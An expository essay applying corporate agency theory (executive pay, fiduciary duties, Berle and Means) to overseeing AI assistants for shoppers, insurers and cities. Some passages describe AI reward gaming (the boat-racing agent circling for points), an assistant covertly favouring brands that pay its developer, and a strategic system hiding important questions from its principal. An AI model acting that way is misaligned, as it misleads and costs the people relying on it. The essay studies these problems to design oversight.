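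A bounty pays people who find faults, even if they have no contract to win. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes, and in 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped its users' photographs. The prize must cover failed searches as well as successful ones. If a search takes three days of work worth £900, and one search in five finds something, the prize has to exceed £4,500. A fault that costs 10,000 users £15 each a year is worth finding at that price, but no single user would offer the prize. The developer could offer it, but would then decide what counts as a fault. A consumer association or a regulator would have less reason to define faults narrowly.

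Testers, bounty hunters, and the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can supply information, but they cannot make anyone act on it. An activist fund's report on a company would likewise have little effect if the fund had no votes and no other shareholders to ask for theirs.

### Which AI principals could have an activist

An AI system is easiest to challenge when its principal is an organisation, because someone there can decide to replace it and rivals will pay for the chance to persuade them. The organisation can also create a challenger internally. If the insurer's finance department had to cover overpaid claims from its own budget, its head would have a reason to question the assistant even if the claims director did not. She would need the right to take her questions to the audit committee, because otherwise the claims director could ignore her.

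The man whose assistant orders his groceries cannot have an activist in the strict sense, because he has no fellow owners. A rival supplier of assistants can only try to get his attention, for example by asking him to forward last year's receipts and telling him that its assistant would have saved him £40. This takes him much less effort than checking baskets, but rivals may prefer to compete on the monthly price, which he can see, and take the same payments from expensive brands. His current assistant also knows his tastes, so a rule that lets him transfer its record of them would make switching easier.

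All the users of one assistant can share a challenger. If 10,000 members of a consumer association each pay the developer £60 a year, the developer could lose £600,000 in annual revenue if the association advises them to leave. In Britain, the government has given certain consumer bodies, such as Which?, the right to send the competition regulator a "super-complaint", which the regulator must answer within ninety days. Members who never read about the dispute would also benefit, provided the developer corrects the bias for everyone and doesn't just buy off the people who complained.

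The city's residents need a challenger most, and they have a vote, but no outsider can buy a larger share of the benefit. Someone whose better road ranking saves the city £400,000 a year gets only £2 of it. An opposition councillor gains if the issue wins votes, but road rankings seldom decide elections. The council could offer a tenth of the first year's saving, £40,000 in this case, to anyone who submits a better ranking method, as judged by an independent engineer. It could also promise to debate any objection signed by 500 residents, which would let a local Chevedden force an answer without spending much.

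The engineer would have to look at the whole city's results, because a resident can gain by moving her street up the list at the expense of others, whereas a shareholder who raises the value of her own shares raises everyone else's too.

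## Setting the agent's incentives and duties

Panels, advisers and challengers all depend on somebody watching on the owner's behalf. An owner would need less of their help if the agent served her well even when unwatched. Companies have tried to get managers to do this by linking their pay to shareholders' gains and by placing them under legal duties. Neither method requires the owner to follow each decision, but somebody has to set the pay, and somebody has to sue when a manager breaks a duty.

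### Paying managers like owners

In the perk model, the founder flew first class once his share of the fare was small enough. Incentive pay reverses this by tying a manager's wealth to the shareholders', which gives the manager a reason to look after their money even if they never check.

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, measured how closely chief executives' wealth followed shareholders' wealth at large American companies between 1974 and 1986. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the chief executive gained or lost about $3.25. About $2.50 of this came from shares he already owned, because the median chief executive held about a quarter of one per cent of the company. Changes in pay, share options and the risk of dismissal made up the other 75 cents. A chief executive who wasted $10 million on a grand headquarters would therefore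 lose about $32,500, which might not be enough to deter him.

The incentive looks less weak at a very large company. If a $10 billion company loses a tenth of its value, a chief executive with the same incentives loses $3.25 million. Few people could bear a tenth of the company's loss, which would be $100 million, and a cautious manager would want far higher pay for taking that risk, so the incentives could not have been much stronger. Companies granted executives many more stock options in the 1990s, so the 1990 estimate no longer describes typical pay.

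Lipartito and Morii object to the whole approach. They argue that policies meant to resolve the conflict between owners and managers made Berle and Means's larger problem worse by leaving insiders in control of corporate property with less responsibility to society.

### Pay for luck

Suppose an oil company promises its chief executive 1 per cent of any rise in profit. A war abroad pushes up the price of oil, profit rises by $500 million and he collects $5 million for something he had no part in. The board could instead pay him 1 per cent of any rise beyond that of similar companies. If their profits rose by $480 million each, he would be responsible for at most $20 million of the rise and would earn $200,000.

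In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether boards filter luck out of executives' pay. They isolated changes in companies' results that executives could not have caused, such as those due to oil prices, exchange rates and the fortunes of the whole industry. Pay responded as much to a dollar of luck as to any other dollar. Their explanation, reflected in the subtitle *The Ones Without Principals Are*, was that executives are paid for luck when they lack a principal. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by roughly a quarter to a third.

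Competition for executives is a more innocent explanation for some of this. When oil is expensive, rival companies will pay more for experienced oil executives, so a board may have to raise pay to keep its own. This competition does not easily explain why a large shareholder on the board makes a difference, although companies with such shareholders may differ in other ways.

An incentive scheme needs an attentive principal, at least when it is written and whenever conditions change. Somebody has to choose the measure, adjust it for luck and notice if the manager finds an easy way to improve it. A chief executive who chose most of the board will probably face less of this scrutiny. For shareholders who read nothing, a badly designed scheme may be worse than a plain salary, because it pays the manager more without making him work harder for them.

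### Duties an absent owner can rely on

American law places directors and senior managers under fiduciary duties, which require them to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay reasonable attention. Kolt points out that such duties spare the principal from writing down every prohibition. The duty of loyalty already forbids a director to sell the company's land to his brother for half its value, so shareholders don't need to prohibit the sale themselves. It protects even shareholders who have never heard of the land.

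Courts enforce the duty of care much less strictly. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and they normally let the decision stand even if it turned out badly. Judges know less about the business than the directors do and review a decision only after its result is known. Directors who had to pay for every failed venture would also avoid risks that shareholders with money in many companies would accept.

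In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors of the Trans Union company liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting with very little information. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. Many did, so careless directors rarely pay anything. Directors can still be held liable for disloyalty, but a duty protects absent owners only if somebody is able and willing to sue.

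In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money recovered. Suppose a director overcharges a $10 billion company by $3 million for a building he owns. An investor with $100,000 of shares has lost $30, which is too little to justify suing. A lawyer who expects a quarter of the recovery stands to earn $750,000 and will look for a shareholder willing to serve as plaintiff. The lawyer may also prefer a quick, small settlement to a full recovery, and small shareholders have little reason to object.

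Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders who bring a derivative suit to own together up to 3 per cent of the shares. In this company, 3 per cent is worth $300 million, 3,000 times what the investor owns. If the company set that threshold, its directors would owe her the same duties as before, but she would depend on much larger shareholders to enforce them.

### Training in place of pay

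An AI system doesn't need income, so cutting its bonus would not motivate it. Developers could design one to value its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to remove. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task. A bonus would not fix that problem even if it could motivate the agent.

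For an AI agent, training takes the place of pay. In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, and training adjusts the system to score higher. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the right payment for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, courts cannot verify everything, and some terms cost more to write than they are worth.

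Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to collect points by circling targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such failures are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for a reward that is wrong in places.

Research on employees who have several tasks suggests that rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure can draw effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, it will get more test practice and less of the teaching that tests do not measure. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even when the school could easily pay the bonus. The same applies to the insurer's claims assistant, whose developer can measure speed and the size of payments much more easily than whether a refusal was fair.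 A strong reward for low payments would probably produce more wrong refusals. A weaker reward would save the insurer less money but avoid some of those refusals.

The insurer can still use money to influence the developer, but it can also repeat the oil company's mistake. The small claims that the assistant settles come to £8 million a year. Suppose the contract pays the developer a tenth of any reduction. If a mild winter brings fewer burst pipes and claims fall by 10 per cent, the insurer pays the developer £80,000 for a fall it did not cause. The developer would earn the same bonus if claims fell because valid ones were refused.

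A better contract would have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's answers. The developer would earn its bonus if the two sets of decisions agreed closely, and lose some of it for errors in either direction. Mild winters wouldn't affect the bonus, because staff and assistant would be deciding the same claims. But the insurer has to draw the sample itself each year, because a developer that chose the claims could influence its own bonus, like a manager who sets his own pay.

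### Filling the gaps in an instruction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that developers reward for carrying boxes across a room. During training the room is empty. Later someone leaves a vase in the way, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she might be ashamed of breaking it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract.

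Developers can't solve this by adding a rule about vases, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, the worker should save time even if the vase breaks. In some communities, however, the vase may be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some ability to use outside norms to interpret incomplete instructions.

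Agency law has developed such norms for human agents. Kolt takes them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Under its rules an agent should:

- interpret an instruction reasonably, in light of what the principal wants;
- tell the principal about facts he would want to know;
- take no benefit from the principal's transactions and not use his confidential information for anyone else;
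- stop acting when circumstances have changed so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree.

All of these help a principal who isn't watching, and the last one directly addresses forgotten standing instructions. If the grocery shopper's two children leave home, a loyal housekeeper would not keep ordering food for four until he complained. An AI assistant could treat a run of returned items or a changed address as a reason to check the order with him again.

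The rule about reasonable interpretation also applies to small purchases. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist's account of an AI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. People rarely set a maximum price when they ask someone to buy eggs, because they expect a human shopper to know that $31 is too much.

Kolt thinks agency law will not be enough. Courts would struggle to decide what an AI system knew and failed to disclose. Damages and disgrace do not deter software, and a principal such as the insurer may not be able to stop a system without heavy losses.

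Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it to the software as if it were a person. Engineers can then design the system and its surroundings to meet that specification. Much of the control comes from the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other. Through such an interface, the shopper's bank could enforce his weekly spending limit. This is stronger than a legal duty in one respect, because it prevents a payment over the limit instead of punishing somebody afterwards.

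Within the limit, the assistant can still choose a £4 jar of coffee from a brand that pays its developer over a £3 jar he would have liked as much. Desai and Riedl find that current training to align AI systems with human values leaves out the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add them. An outside tester could check for loyalty by running the same 1,000 orders twice, with the brand paying the developer in only one run. If the assistant chose the brand noticeably more often in that run, it would be favouring the payer.

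The legal duty should fall on the developer, because a court can order a company to pay. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions promoted the user's interests. If courts applied the presumption to developers, the shopper would not have to find the bias himself. Someone would still have to bring the complaint, and his £15 a year would not pay for a lawyer. A regulator, or a consumer association acting for all 10,000 users, could bring it instead, as lawyers working for a share of the recovery do for shareholders.

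### When the principal makes things worse

An attentive principal can also cause losses. In *Principal Costs*, the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire (2017) argue that studies of companies focus too much on the losses managers cause. When investors exercise control, they too can make honest mistakes or pursue private interests. The best arrangement minimises the total losses from both sides, and Goshen and Squire expect it to differ from company to company. A founder with an unusual gift for the business might reasonably keep control that investors would use badly. The table applies their distinction to the insurer.

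| Who decides | Loss from an honest mistake | Loss from a private interest |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's staff | A manager overrules a correct refusal because he misreads the policy | A sales manager gets generous payments for a client he wants to keep |
| The assistant | It misreads a builder's estimate | An update from the developer favours repair firms that pay it |

Suppose the assistant decides 100 claims and gets 2 wrong. A manager who reviews them all corrects 1 of the mistakes but makes 5 correct decisions wrong. The insurer ends up with 6 mistakes instead of 2, and has paid for his time. Before the insurer asks him to be more active, it should compare the mistakes he corrects with the mistakes he adds. If he adds more than he corrects on routine claims but is good at spotting fraud, he should review only the claims where fraud is likely.

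Economic theory gives another reason to hold back. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an employee puts less effort into learning about a project if a well-informed boss may overrule him. A boss who stays uninformed can credibly promise not to interfere, so the employee works harder to find the best option. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to powerful future AI systems only speculatively. It fits the insurer's human claims handlers better than it fits the assistant, because the possibility of being overruled does not make the assistant careless.

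A principal who holds back still needs to hear about the decisions that are his to make. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence about its aims, since a badly aligned system loses more by being overruled than a well aligned one. But a strategic system could ask many harmless questions and keep quiet about the important ones, so the number of questions is weak evidence of its aims. For the £6,000 kitchen, one question about the width of a cupboard is more useful to the man than twenty about the colour of the handles.

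### What an agent owes an owner who has stopped watching

Fiduciary duties assume that the agent should serve the principal. Berle and Means questioned whether owners who had given up control still deserved to have a company run for them alone. Berle had earlier argued about a similar question with E. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard law professor.

In 1931 Berle wrote that managers could use their powers only for the benefit of all the shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. He worried about managers who answered to nobody. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, shared this concern but disputed the view that a company is run solely for its stockholders' private gain. He wrote that the public increasingly saw it as an institution with "a social service as well as a profit-making function" (quoted in TriplePundit, 2015), and he pointed to executives who already spoke of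 their responsibility to employees and the public.

Berle replied that the law could not drop its emphasis on shareholders until somebody offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Otherwise managers could justify whatever they liked by appealing to the public good. He accepted that shareholders might one day rank equally with workers, customers and the community, or even below them. Dodd took up the enforcement problem himself three years later in an article entitled *Is Effective Enforcement of the Fiduciary Duties of Corporate Managers Practicable?*

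The 1932 book went further than Berle's reply. It argued that passive owners, by surrendering control of their property and responsibility for it, had also surrendered the right to have the company run solely in their interest. Their rights would still protect them from plunder by those in control, but would have to yield once society had worked out a convincing system of obligations to the community. Bratton notes that this also required managers to become a "purely neutral technocracy". Smith, Tennent and Russell, in *Berle and Means' The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, read the book as an early stakeholder theory, which holds that a company should serve everyone it affects, and connect this to Berle's and Means's military service.

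The argument rests on something like a bargain in which shareholders gave up control and received an investment they could sell at any time and did not have to manage. That describes a wealthy investor in 1932 reasonably well, but it is less accurate for a worker who had put her savings into shares because she had no other pension.

The man with the grocery assistant agreed to much less. He decided to stop approving baskets, but nobody told him that the assistant would start choosing more expensive brands. Under common law, a principal's consent normally excuses an agent's conflict of interest only if the agent has disclosed the material facts. On this principle, he kept his claim to a loyal assistant when he stopped checking. Berle and Means would not have let the developer profit from his silence either. They held that only the community, not those in control, could have a better claim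 than the owners, and the community does not benefit when he overpays for groceries.

Some principals never chose to be inattentive. A daughter may set up an assistant for a father with dementia, who cannot check the orders it places or remember that it exists. The child who inherits a business in Means's example does not have a weaker claim for being passive. The law places especially strict duties on guardians and trustees because the people they serve often can't supervise them. By that reasoning, a developer should owe more to a user who cannot supervise an assistant than to one who can.

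The argument about passive owners fits the insurer better. The insurer has the money and staff to supervise its assistant but chose to move those staff elsewhere, and its decisions affect customers who had no say. Customers have a right to a fair decision whether or not the insurer is watching, but without supervision there is no person who might put fairness before savings in a doubtful case. A regulator could reasonably require an unsupervised assistant to pass doubtful refusals to a person or settle them in the customer's favour.

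Kolt would widen the duty for AI agents generally to take account of people other than the user, but leaves open how to weigh their interests. Berle's objection to Dodd applies here. If a developer must serve "society" but no one can enforce that duty, the developer decides what society wants. A rule about doubtful refusals is narrower, and a customer can complain to a regulator when an insurer breaks it.

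The city's residents are both the owners and the community, so no other group is waiting to take over their claim. Their silence could still shift benefits among them if the road-repair system gave weight to the number of letters from each street. A street of tired parents who never write would then lose repairs to a street of retired lawyers who write every month. The officials have a duty to ensure that the silent street's potholes are measured in the same way as everyone else's.
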